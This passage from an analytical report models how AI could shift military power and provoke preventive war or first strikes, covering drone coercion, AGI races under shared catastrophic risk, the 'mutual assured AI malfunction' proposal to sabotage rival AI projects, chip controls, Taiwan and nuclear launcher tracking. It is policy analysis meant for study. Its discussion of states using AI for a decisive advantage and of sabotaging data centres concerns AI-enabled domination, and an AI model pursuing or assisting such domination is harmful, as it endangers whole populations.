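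If the defender will probably be resolved, it should reverse the rule and spend the 10 only when unresolved. With a 75% chance of being resolved, it spends an average of 24 without a rule, 7.5 with the ordinary rule and 2.5 with the reversed one. The chance of war is the same in all three cases because attackers learn the same thing about the defender.

The model shows savings, but achieving them requires the attacker to trust that the rule is still running. A government that lacks resolve would be strongly tempted to override its algorithm once a crisis began, and foreigners can't inspect classified software. A public law is easier to check, but someone still has to judge how resolved the government is and may have reason to lie about it.

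### Drone strikes in Pakistan

Researchers have studied the American drone campaign in Pakistan more closely than any other attempt to coerce people with drones. Strikes rose from 36 in 2008 to 122 in 2010. Pilots flew the drones remotely and the targets were militant groups, so the campaign is only indirect evidence about AI-backed threats between states.

Lindsay argues that people who face machines may respond by attacking civilians, and he cites a study by Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh as consistent with this. The study compared drone strikes with the militant violence that followed. Walsh (2018) reports in *Is Technology the Answer?* that attacks increased after strikes that killed militants, especially attacks on poorly protected targets in large cities far from the tribal areas where the drones operated. Attacks did not increase after strikes that killed civilians, which makes public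 anger a less likely cause, at least in the short run.

Walsh's explanations could hold even if the militants never doubted American resolve. Most of the groups couldn't reach the United States, but they could attack Pakistani cities to pressure their government to stop helping with the strikes. The drones also couldn't reliably tell one group's members from another's, so militants whom Washington had no particular wish to kill were still in danger and had reason to join forces with its main enemies. Walsh also cites evidence that insurgent violence rose after air strikes in Afghanistan, so the cause may be bombing in general, whether or not the aircraft has a pilot.

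The best evidence from Pakistan that drones can deter comes from *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore, 2019), which found much less violence in the area where the drones operated. In the year before the drone programme, insurgents there carried out about 21 attacks a month, causing about 100 casualties. Mir and Moore associate the programme with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. The damage from the strikes can't explain the whole decline, and they attribute much of it to militants changing their behaviour because they expected to be hit.

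Both findings could be true if militants moved some of their attacks from the tribal areas to the cities. To judge the whole campaign, an analyst would have to count the attacks and the resulting deaths in both places.

Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, compared terrorist groups' attacks after drone strikes that hit their leaders with their attacks after strikes that missed. Whether a missile hits depends partly on luck, so this comparison is fairer than most. In three of the six months after a hit, groups carried out between 47.7% and 70.3% more attacks than after a miss. A miss also shows that the United States is willing to strike, so the difference probably comes from losing the leader, not from what the group thought about American resolve.

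A threat also works badly if giving in doesn't bring safety. Grieco and Hutto, in an article quoted by the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), judge that armed drones are poor tools for coercing terrorists, partly because they make promises of restraint less convincing. When strikes are cheap and a drone is always overhead, a group that stops fighting can't be confident that the strikes will stop too.

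### Working through a case

An analyst should first establish what each side holds and what act A wants to prevent. In the earlier example of the 60–40 border, A wants to prevent an invasion. A's planners believe that AI has raised their chance of winning to 60% and cut A's losses to 5, and that B's losses would be 15. On these figures, war is worth 25 to B, far less than the 40 it already has, so the planners conclude that B won't attack.

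Next, the analyst needs to estimate the loss B's leaders would feel. If B has replaced many of its soldiers with machines, they may feel a loss of only 8, which makes war worth 32 to them, still too little to make them attack. Then the analyst needs B's own estimate of A's chance, after allowing for what B has seen and what it could repair. If B has never seen the software work and still expects even odds, war is worth 42 to its leaders, and they attack. Using A's estimate of its own strength instead of B's estimate of it is probably the easiest way to get the answer backwards.

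The next factor is A's cost of war, which planners often confuse with the cost of its strikes. If B can hit A's cities, A may lose 20 instead of 5. War is then worth 40 to A, even with a 60% chance of winning, so A would give up as much as 20 of its 60 to avoid fighting. B could take a piece of the strip worth less than 20 without starting a war, although A's threat might still prevent a full invasion.

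The last thing to estimate is what B expects if it does as A wants. Suppose B now accepts that A would win 60% of the time and its leaders again feel a loss of 15, so war is worth 25 to them. If they are sure that A will later take another 20 whatever they do, peace is worth only 20, and they will fight even though they believe A's threat completely.

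## Judging whether a coming advantage invites preventive war

B may believe every threat A makes and still attack, because it expects A to be much stronger next year. To test for this, an analyst compares what B would get from a war now with the most A could offer B in exchange for waiting.

### Why A can't buy enough time

Suppose the strip brings its holder a benefit of 1 a year, and both states value each year's benefit at 0.9 times the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9). Holding the strip forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Each side loses 2 by fighting, a fifth of the total as in the original example, and the winner keeps the strip forever.

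B has even odds today, so war is worth 3.0 to it (half of 10, minus 2). A's new AI will cut B's odds to 30% next year, when war will be worth only 1.0 to B. From then on, A has no reason to leave B with more than that. This year, A can give up at most the year's entire benefit of 1, so peace is worth at most 1.9 to B (1 + 0.9 × 1.0). B attacks because war is worth more.

Both sides lose by fighting. If A let B have 40% of the benefit every year, B would get 4 and A would get 6, whereas war leaves each with 3. But A can't commit to that deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains that the side that is weak now has to satisfy an opponent that is only temporarily strong, but if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the side that is weak now is certain to want to break its promise later. A would have to hand over 2.1 this year to satisfy B, and there is only 1 to hand over.

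If the same 20-point fall takes five years, B's odds are still 46% next year and war will still be worth 2.6. Peace can then be worth up to 3.3, so B waits. In general, B attacks if

pV − c > 1 + d(qV − c)

where p is B's chance of winning now, q is its chance next year, V is the strip's total value, c is B's cost of war and d is the discount factor. With even odds and these costs, the threshold is a fall of about 8 points in one year.

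| B's odds next year | War now is worth | Peace is worth at most | Does B attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.7 | No |
| 46% | 3.0 | 3.3 | No |
| 40% | 3.0 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 30% | 3.0 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 30%, but war costs 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |

In the last row, B would give up the strip next year rather than fight for it, so B gets only this year's benefit from peace, which is still as much as it would get from war. If B would lose the equivalent of four or more years of that benefit by fighting, attacking isn't worthwhile however far its odds of winning are going to fall.

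Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism behind revolutions and civil wars. Nobody in the example misjudges anything, and Fearon stresses that such wars can happen even when states understand each other's motives perfectly, so better intelligence may not help. Powell points out that British leaders became more willing to fight in the 1930s as they learned more about what Hitler wanted.

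### Distant, doubtful and temporary advantages

If B expects its position to weaken in five years, it would do better to attack just before then than to attack today. The analyst therefore needs to ask when B's last good chance to attack will come and whether B could recognise it.

B may also doubt that A's AI will work. If the AI would cut B's odds to 30% by working and leave them at 50% by failing, B attacks when it thinks the AI has more than a 39% chance of working.

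A lead that lasts only a year may be no safer than a lasting one. During that year A has a 70% chance of winning a war and knows that this will soon fall back to 50%. War that year is worth 5.0 to A and peace at most 3.7, so A attacks. B can foresee this, so it has the same reason as before to fight now, at even odds.

A can avoid the war by rising more slowly. If it spreads the 20 points over three years, B's odds never fall fast enough to justify an attack. A then ends up with 7 instead of the 3 it would get from war, assuming it gives B no more than it has to. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the dangers of rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of intellectual work. They argue that racing is in nobody's interest, even the likely winner's.

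Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view of speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. She may be right about this problem of private information, but a faster race also compresses the shift in power into fewer years, which makes the commitment problem worse.

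### Slow inputs and quick software

Fearon and Powell were not writing about AI, but combining their condition with the earlier formula for military strength suggests which kinds of AI are dangerous. Suppose A's AI layer becomes ten times better while B's stays the same, and each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. B's chance of winning falls from 50% to 35% if the elasticity is 0.5, and to 19% if it is 2.

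If the whole change comes in one year, B attacks at either elasticity. Spreading the change over two years is enough to prevent war at the lower elasticity, but at the higher one the change has to take about five years. If AI needs munitions, training and doctrine to be useful, the motive for preventive war is therefore weaker, because the shift in power is smaller and takes longer.

Software that improves weapons A already owns is more worrying. A could send better guidance software to thousands of stored drones in a week or, without building anything, start using a new method to find hidden missile launchers. B would get little warning, which makes it harder for B to attack in time but could also leave B suspecting a sudden jump in A's strength every year.

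Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that large and rapid economic shifts between states are extremely rare, which is some reason to worry less about preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems still create a significant risk of war before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The main disagreement is over whether AI could change the balance of power much faster than economic growth ever has.

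### Promising not to abuse an advantage

Since the war comes from a promise that B can't trust, A could try to make the promise more believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They consider the extreme case where AI gives one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it can get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt that this is possible, but fear of it might lead a rival to attack.

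They examine four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | Example | When the state pays | Can it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would damage its reputation if broken | Only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now on making AI models follow rules | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Continued spending on the same research | Later, whatever it does | No |
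| Reducible cost | Assets that a third party holds and returns if the state keeps its word | Now, with a refund for restraint | Yes, if the deposit exceeds the gain from domination |

Sunk and instalment costs can't show that a state gaining an advantage is peaceful, because an aggressive state would pay them too. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, since it plans to dominate everyone afterwards. Once it has the advantage, the money is gone whether or not it carries out that plan, so the expense doesn't affect what it does next.

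The other two signals change that later choice, but only if the penalty outweighs the value of domination, so it has to be enormous. If domination is worth 50, a reputational loss of 10 for breaking a promise would not reassure a rival, but the loss of a deposit of 60 would. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries might be too weak to do so. A deposit that looks huge today could also look small to a country that AI had made much richer.

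One of Patell and Guest's more practical ideas is to house American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, but the host could destroy them if Washington broke its word. If the United States wanted to attack its rival, it would then have to seize the chips at the same time. It is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to this now, and Patell and Guest say that such schemes are far outside normal policy.

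A signal of peaceful intent can also fail because a peaceful government may later become aggressive or lose an election to an aggressive party. In the model, the rival holds back only if the chance of this is at most c/L, where c is what the rival loses by going to war and L is what it loses if the other state dominates it. If c is 20 and L is 100, the rival holds back only if the chance is at most 20%.

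A rival's doubts make it easier to prevent an attack. Before attacking, the rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that Washington would abuse it. If it gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones are true, the chance of all three is 12.5%, which is too low for it to attack. In such cases, a fairly weak signal of reassurance could matter by keeping a nervous rival's estimate below the 20% threshold for attacking.

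AI that refuses to help attack other countries would be a stronger guarantee, but nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also need proof that no secret model existed. Patell and Guest suggest at least writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave. The Pentagon pushed in the other direction in its dispute with Anthropic, demanding fewer limits from its supplier.

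### When the disaster would be shared

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that another possible restraint, fear of the AI itself, won't stop rivals. This holds even though each seems to have a strong reason to delay if a badly controlled system could ruin both countries.

In Tan's model, two players race to deploy AGI. The AI is safe with probability s, in which case the first to deploy wins a prize V. Otherwise both suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. Deploying costs I. If the player in second place gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

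first: sV − (1 − s)D − I

second: −(1 − s)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever sV is greater than I, however terrible the disaster would be.

With s at one half, I at 10 and D at 100, a player deploys once the prize is worth more than 20, although the gamble doesn't break even until the prize reaches 120. Doubling D raises the break-even prize to 220, but the player still deploys above 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Some of the algebra in the proofs is wrong, but this result follows directly from the payoffs.

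In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits survives. The prospect of a worse disaster deters a nuclear attack, although it does not deter the deployment of AGI. With the same numbers, Tan's formula for a first strike gives a threshold of 120, which rises to 220 if war becomes twice as destructive.

The contrast depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other deploys anyway and is just as careless. Suppose instead that when one waits, the other also holds back with probability h. The threshold then becomes

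[I + h(1 − s)D]/s

The model describes Tan's race when h is zero and the nuclear standoff when h is one. When h is one half, the threshold is 70, and it rises to 120 if the disaster is twice as bad. A worse disaster therefore deters deployment more, provided that one side's restraint makes the other's more likely. Tan would reply that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. That may be true, but it is a claim about current politics that the model does not prove.

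Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. If the runner-up got half the prize, nobody would gain by going first. A country that can copy the leader within months may well get a substantial share.

### Threatening sabotage

Real states, unlike the players in Tan's race, can interfere with each other. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on this, called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres if necessary. Since every state would expect this, none would gain by trying.

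They think something like this situation already exists, and that states should make it more stable. They suggest making clear which steps would follow which provocations, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

In the earlier example, if B can delay A's jump by a year, war next year will still be worth 3.0 to B, so peace can be worth up to 3.7 before subtracting B's losses from the sabotage. B therefore prefers sabotage to war as long as those losses, including the risk that A retaliates, are less than 0.7. But B has to repeat the sabotage every year, and it could lose far more than 0.7 if A takes one attack for the start of a war.

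Lonergan doubts that states can deter the development of AI in this way. A state making a threat has to tell its rival what not to do, and nobody can say which signs would show that a project was close to superintelligence. The threat may also not be frightening enough if everyone believes that success would bring an enormous advantage. She also objects that the proposal treats building a system and putting it to effective military use as the same event. She is more sympathetic to threatening specific things that AI depends on, such as power supplies, data centres and access to chips.

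In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, with no way to test the plan, while the defender used decoys and cut its systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived by ship. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still protect its survival, and falling behind would be far less dangerous than starting a war to prevent it.

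But leaders might not believe him. Karl Mueller's chapter in the same volume stresses that their decisions depend on what they expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. He also points out that China might not want to stop American progress, because it could let the Americans do the expensive research and then copy the results.

Mueller's advice on protecting AI projects conflicts with the proposal for mutual sabotage. He suggests hardening and hiding the projects and keeping spare capacity, which would make attacks less likely to succeed. But mutual sabotage requires each side to stay vulnerable, so a state that buried its data centres would appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. He also notes that a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination, which makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening retaliation.

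Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered their critics later in 2025. Patell and Guest quote them as claiming that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, which would leave deterrence as the only safe choice. Patell and Guest object that states could build trust deliberately. The best reply to the concern about unclear thresholds is that the proposed responses are graduated, so a state can begin with spying and minor sabotage without identifying the exact moment of danger. That reduces the harm from a mistake, but it also means that states would attack each other's companies on weak evidence.

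Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, proposes that states first agree on safety and security standards and threaten force only over extreme violations. This would make the threshold for using force much clearer, but it requires cooperation that the sabotage proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

### How long a lead lasts

A rival that can catch up soon has less to fear, unless the leader can use its advantage immediately. The best available measure of how quickly a rival could catch up is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that downloadable models trail closed ones by seven months. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. The actual gap may be larger, because companies also have models they haven't released.

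Part of the reason is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that one American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the gap could widen again once American companies learn to block the copying.

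The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet its lead in models is still short. Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run. China might have a model nearly as good as an American one but be able to run far fewer copies of it, and comparing the models' test scores would not show this difference.

Six months to a year seems a reasonable estimate of the American lead in the models themselves. Suppose AI will eventually raise a state's chance of winning a war by 20 percentage points, but its army needs three years to make full use of it. If A starts seven months before B and both adopt it at the same steady rate, A's advantage never exceeds about 4 points, half of what would give B a reason to attack. If the software instead upgrades existing forces immediately, A has the full 20-point advantage for seven months, and the earlier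 problem of a temporary lead returns.

Patell and Guest note that better AI can speed up AI research, so a small lead might grow into a large one. Past gaps would then be a poor guide to future ones, and analysts should watch whether the gap is widening as well as how long it is.

### Chip controls and Taiwan

A state that fears falling behind can try to slow its rival instead of attacking it. If B has even odds and expects to lose 10 points next year, it prefers war. If it can hold the loss to 5 points by denying A advanced chips, peace becomes worth up to 3.25 and B waits. Export controls can therefore replace force, and they are much easier to reverse than a bombing raid. Brundage also suggests using them as an incentive, by making access to the newest chips depend on meeting agreed standards.

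The danger is that chip controls give China the same fear. If China expects to lose 10 points in a year because of them, it becomes the state with a reason to fight early. Monteiro and Debs, drawing on work by Dale Copeland, note that trade supports peace only when states don't fear that their partners will cut them off. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to restrain its expansion, and Japan attacked within months. The comparison is limited because Japan's navy could not sail without oil, whereas China's existing ships and missiles work without new AI chips. The controls threaten China's future strength, which leaves more time for diplomacy.

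Taiwan makes the problem worse because its factories produce most of the world's advanced chips. Powell finds that bargaining over something that affects future power can fail the same way as bargaining during a power shift, because whoever gives it up is weaker in the next negotiation. He gives the Golan Heights in 1967 as an example. If control of Taiwan brought control of advanced computing, Washington could not easily assume that a concession there would be its last.

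But an invasion might not bring China the chips. The factories depend on foreign machines, materials and skilled engineers, and could stop working even if the buildings survived. It could still make sense to Beijing to seize or destroy them to deny chips to the United States. Chip controls add to that temptation, because China loses less from the factories closing if it already can't buy the best Taiwanese chips.

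Taiwan also lacks the protection that Fearon thinks nuclear weapons give the great powers. Missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific, and he warns that better AI targeting could help China disable those forces early in an attack on the island. A conventional advantage might therefore tempt China to attack Taiwan even though it would be useless for conquering the United States.

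China's expectations for its own chip industry may matter more than how strict export controls are today. If its leaders think domestic factories will catch up in a few years, they can wait. But if they expect to fall further behind each year, and believe that an invasion would no longer succeed after a certain date, the controls are more likely to hasten a war than to serve as a substitute for one.

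## Judging whether a crisis could tip into a first strike

Leaders in a crisis fear what a rival may do in the next few hours, whereas preventive war comes from fear of what a rival will be able to do in a few years. The analyst therefore has to compare how each side would fare by striking first with how it would fare by waiting.

A and B each hold half of the strip, which is worth 100 in total, and each would lose 15 in a war. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, a first strike is worth 45 (60 − 15). Waiting is worth 50, so both wait. If striking first raises the chance to 70%, or if the loss from war falls to 5, a first strike is worth 55 and both have a reason to attack. AI could do either, since well-coordinated surprise attacks raise the chance of winning and replacing soldiers with machines reduces the loss.

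But waiting is worth 50 only if the rival waits too. When whoever strikes first wins 60% of the time, a state that waits and is attacked wins only 40% of the time, so the war is worth 25 to it. If both attack at once, the odds are even and war is worth 35 to each. A state that would prefer peace will therefore attack if it thinks the rival is likely enough to do so. The chance has to be above

1 − a/c

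where a is the number of percentage points that striking first adds to the chance of winning, and c is the cost of war.

| Chance of winning after striking first | Cost of war | A state attacks if it puts the chance of being attacked above |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 15 | 67% |
| 60% | 15 | 33% |
| 60% | 12 | 17% |
| 64% | 15 | 7% |
| 60% | 5 | It attacks anyway |

At 64%, neither state gains by attacking a peaceful rival, but each prefers to strike first once it is just 7% sure that an attack is coming. A false report could easily create that much suspicion. An analyst who checks only whether a first strike beats peace would miss this risk and call the crisis stable.

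### When a challenge provokes a challenge

The economist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of fear to a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Baliga and Sjöström turned Schelling's informal ideas about crises into a model in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019). Their model covers moves short of a surprise attack, such as sending troops onto disputed land and leaving the other side to decide whether to fight over it.

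In the model, two states each hold part of a territory. Each decides at the same moment whether to challenge the other by ordering its army to occupy a larger share, and it can't take the order back. If neither challenges, the border doesn't move. If both challenge, they fight at odds that depend on their military strength. If only one does, the other can give up the land or fight for it, and the challenger usually has better odds in that fight because it moved first.

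Challenging can itself harm a state, for example through sanctions or a damaged reputation, and only that state knows how much. It can even help, if the leader gains at home by looking tough. Baliga and Sjöström doubt that Mao and Nehru fully understood each other's domestic problems before China and India went to war in 1962.

A challenger demands the most land that the other state would give up rather than fight. If only one state challenges, it therefore gets the land it demands without a war, and war happens only when both challenge.

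If each state knew the other's costs exactly, the game could have several equilibria, and the theory couldn't predict who would back down. With enough uncertainty about those costs, only one equilibrium remains. A government with very low costs would challenge whatever it expected its rival to do, and one with very high costs never would. A government that is nearly willing to challenge must consider that its rival may be one that certainly will. A slightly more reluctant government must consider both of these types, and so on, until the reasoning determines that every possible government challenges if its private cost is below a cutoff.

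In one of their examples, with the values multiplied by 100, a state values each unit of its own half at 1.5 and each unit of its rival's half at 0.5, because losing land hurts more than gaining it helps. The private cost of a challenge is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. When war costs each side 50 and moving first brings no advantage, each challenges 20% of the time, so they fight 4% of the time. The results below use the same method with other values.

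| Points added by moving first | Cost of war | Value of challenging if the rival doesn't | Value of challenging if the rival does | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 80 | 25 | −30 | 2.6% |
| 30 | 10 | 21.7 | 30 | 5.6% |

The two middle columns compare challenging with not challenging, before subtracting the private cost. In the top row, a state that resists a challenge wins only 40% of the time and loses 45 on average from the war. It would rather give up 30 units of land, which is also a loss of 45 for it and a gain of 15 for the challenger. If both states challenge, the odds are even and each loses 35 from the war, 10 less than from giving up the land.

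In the bottom row, where the losses from war are small and moving first brings a large advantage, a state has more reason to challenge if it expects its rival to do the same. Challenges are then strategic complements, and fear of the rival drives the crisis. In the other rows, expecting a challenge makes a state less willing to issue one. Challenges are then strategic substitutes, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

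The chance of war also rises and then falls as the losses from war grow. Raising the losses from 10 to 40 makes each state willing to give up more land to avoid fighting, which makes challenging more tempting. At 40, a state would give up everything, so greater losses only worsen the outcome if both challenge. Baliga and Sjöström think this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars, although a war between the superpowers would have been a disaster.

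The advice depends on the kind of crisis. When challenges are complements, each side is more likely to challenge if it expects the other to do so. Reassurance then helps, and an extremist who stirs up fear can start a war. When they are substitutes, each side is more likely to challenge if it expects the other to back down, so looking weak is dangerous. Misjudging the kind of crisis can do great harm. In 1914 German and British leaders still believed that attackers had the advantage, although trenches had given it to defenders.

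These results depend on several assumptions. If a territory is a matter of national prestige and a government sees little value in holding only part of it, challenges are always substitutes. That may describe Taiwan better than a strip of farmland. The model's players may also be too short-sighted. When Baliga and Sjöström let the two states in their example play twice, neither challenged the first time, because a state that loses land becomes more aggressive later. The model also assumes that a state can always avoid war by giving way. If a state had to fear a surprise attack that started a war automatically, challenges could be complements even when war was very damaging. Challenges are complements in the earlier first-strike example because more fear of an attack always makes striking first more attractive.

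### Which way AI pushes a crisis

Some uses of AI clearly add to the advantage of moving first. A swarm of drones hidden in trucks does most of its damage before the defender reacts, and a cyber weapon may work only once. Other uses reduce the advantage. Software that detects an army's preparations in satellite pictures gives the defender time to scatter its aircraft, and software that quickly repairs a damaged network reduces what an attacker can gain from surprise.

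AI can also raise or lower the cost of war. In the table, the effect of lowering it depends on where the cost starts. Cutting it from 80 to 40 raises the chance of war from 2.6% to 4.7%, but cutting it from 40 to 10 lowers the chance to 2.0%, because both sides will give up less land and a challenge gains less. If the same machines also raise the advantage of moving first from 10 points to 30, the chance of war is 5.6%. Challenges also change from substitutes to complements, so a government that had learned to keep the peace by looking tough would now frighten its rival into a challenge.

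Missile defence raises the same problem. If A uses AI to protect its cities, it has less to fear from a war and will give up less land, so B gains less by challenging. B also has more reason to expect a challenge from A. Both effects hold B back when challenges are substitutes, but when they are complements, fear of A can make B more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström find that in that case A may do better to build less defence than it could.

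### How many launchers would survive

Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that a conventional first strike is hardly worth considering, as long as the attacked state would have enough of them left to retaliate. Strategists use the term "second-strike force" for the weapons that could survive such an attack. States usually protect this force by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them around on trucks.

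An attacker must find a launcher and then hit it to destroy it. If A finds 95% of B's launchers and hits 95% of those it finds, each launcher has about a 90% chance of being destroyed. If A finds only half of them, that chance cannot exceed 50%, however good its missiles are. Sensors and missiles therefore make each other more useful, and software that improves the search makes A's existing missiles more dangerous.

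If A has a 90% chance of destroying each of B's launchers, and each loss is independent of the others, A has a 35% chance of destroying all of them when B has ten. When B has a hundred, the chance falls to about 0.003%.

Independence is a very strong assumption. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that A has broken into the network that carries B's launch orders and can disable every launcher at once. The chance that B can't retaliate is then at least 10%, whether it has ten launchers or a thousand. Splitting the force between two networks with unrelated flaws would cut the chance of losing every launcher this way from 10% to 1%. Checking whether launchers share software, communications or a hiding method is therefore more important than counting them.

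Even a 35% chance of complete success is far too low to justify an attack out of the blue. Suppose each surviving launcher would destroy cities worth 1,000 to A, on the scale where the whole strip is worth 100. Since A already has half the strip, a successful attack would gain it only the other 50. A would therefore have to be more than 95% sure of destroying every launcher, and against ten launchers that means a 99.5% chance of destroying each one.

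The calculation changes if A thinks B is about to launch. Ten launchers would cause damage of 10,000, and striking first would reduce this to 1,000 on average. A therefore loses less by striking if it puts the chance of a launch above about 10%. If A could destroy only half the launchers, the chance would have to be above about 50%. Better tracking may do little to tempt A to strike in peacetime but make it willing to strike on much weaker evidence in a crisis.

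B can work this out too, so it has a reason to launch before it loses its weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that nuclear states may move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously.

Protecting nuclear weapons can look like starting an attack. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) considers a Russian missile whose reactor could keep it in the air for a very long time. Russia could launch it early in a crisis so that an enemy couldn't destroy it on the ground. The enemy might take the launch as a warning to stop or as the start of a nuclear attack. Moving truck-mounted missiles out of their bases or sending submarines to sea is less dramatic but ambiguous in the same way.

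### How fear of tracking enlarges arsenals

B could instead respond to better tracking by building more launchers. Suppose losses are independent and B wants to be 99% sure that at least one launcher survives.

| Chance that A destroys each launcher | Launchers B needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 44 |
| 99% | 459 |

B doesn't know which row of the table it is in, because A won't reveal how well its software works, and B's generals have good reason to plan for the worst. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* argues that states will no longer be able to decide how many launchers, decoys and communication sites are enough, and that states with small arsenals will feel the most pressure. The table supports this: a state with ten launchers is safe if A can destroy half of them but very exposed if A can destroy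 nine-tenths.

An arsenal could therefore grow to several times its size because of software that doesn't work or doesn't exist. A would then see hundreds of new launchers and probably want more missiles to target them.

### Whether AI can really find them

The political scientist Paul Bracken thinks the danger is real. His *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) argues that AI, combined with hacked phones, computer vision, drones and sensors in space, can now track targets that used to survive by moving, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to the app that American car insurers offer, which records a customer's speed, routes and left turns and learns the driver's habits well enough to tell a parent from a teenager. AI could likewise learn how a missile truck usually moves, and its crew and their families may carry phones that could be hacked.

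The analogy also shows the main weakness of his argument. Drivers install the app to get a discount, while a missile crew is trying not to be tracked. It can leave its phones behind, vary its routes and send out decoys. Fearon's objection that an attacker would have to find everything at once still applies.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, study a related contest between states that build nuclear weapons in secret and the inspectors and spies who try to detect them. They report that software for analysing satellite and heat images is promising, but that automatic detection remains difficult when a state hides the signs. They expect AI to help the hiders more steadily than the seekers, because commercial models keep improving while governments tend to upgrade their monitoring only after a crisis. Their model assumes that detectors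 start well ahead. The study is only indirect evidence about finding missile launchers, because a factory is a different target from a launcher on a truck.

The United States successfully tracked Soviet submarines in the 1960s, so Bracken is probably wrong to treat successful tracking as new. The American advantage didn't last, so AI might also expose part of a nuclear force for only a few years at a time. Large and varied forces like those of the United States and Russia would probably survive that. A country with a few dozen launchers on a small road network would be at much greater risk.

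In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their article from two years earlier on AI in the nuclear chain of command. They now judge that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers, but the department is focusing its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

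Their judgment is reassuring about machines taking over launch decisions, but much less so about AI tracking mobile missile launchers. The intelligence software that armies are buying for conventional war could search for these launchers as easily as for tanks, without being labelled nuclear AI.

Conventional targeting software could also cause an unintended nuclear crisis. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that AI-planned attacks could hit sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke retaliation. According to Kimball, India attacked such infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack doesn't always escalate. But if officers approve several thousand targets in quick succession, one of them could easily be a command post that the enemy also uses for its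 nuclear forces.

### Warnings, speed and automatic launch

Michael Horowitz has written about the speed of autonomous weapons as a danger in itself. Citing his work, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that such weapons could destroy command systems, and even nuclear weapons, so quickly that they threaten a state's ability to retaliate. In their review of the debate, Schwartz and Horowitz add that people may not have time to notice and correct a machine's mistake. The stock market recovered from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars within minutes, but a nuclear strike could not be undone.

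AI could also make warnings more accurate, but whether that makes a crisis safer depends on how leaders respond to them. Suppose that B attacks on one day in 10,000. A's warning system catches nearly every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. A ignores them because, as in the earlier example, it strikes only when the chance of an attack is above 10%. AI then cuts false alarms to one day in 10,000. Half the alarms are now real, so A strikes whenever it gets one. As a result, A starts a mistaken war once every 10,000 days on average, whereas it started none when it didn't trust the alarms enough to act on them.

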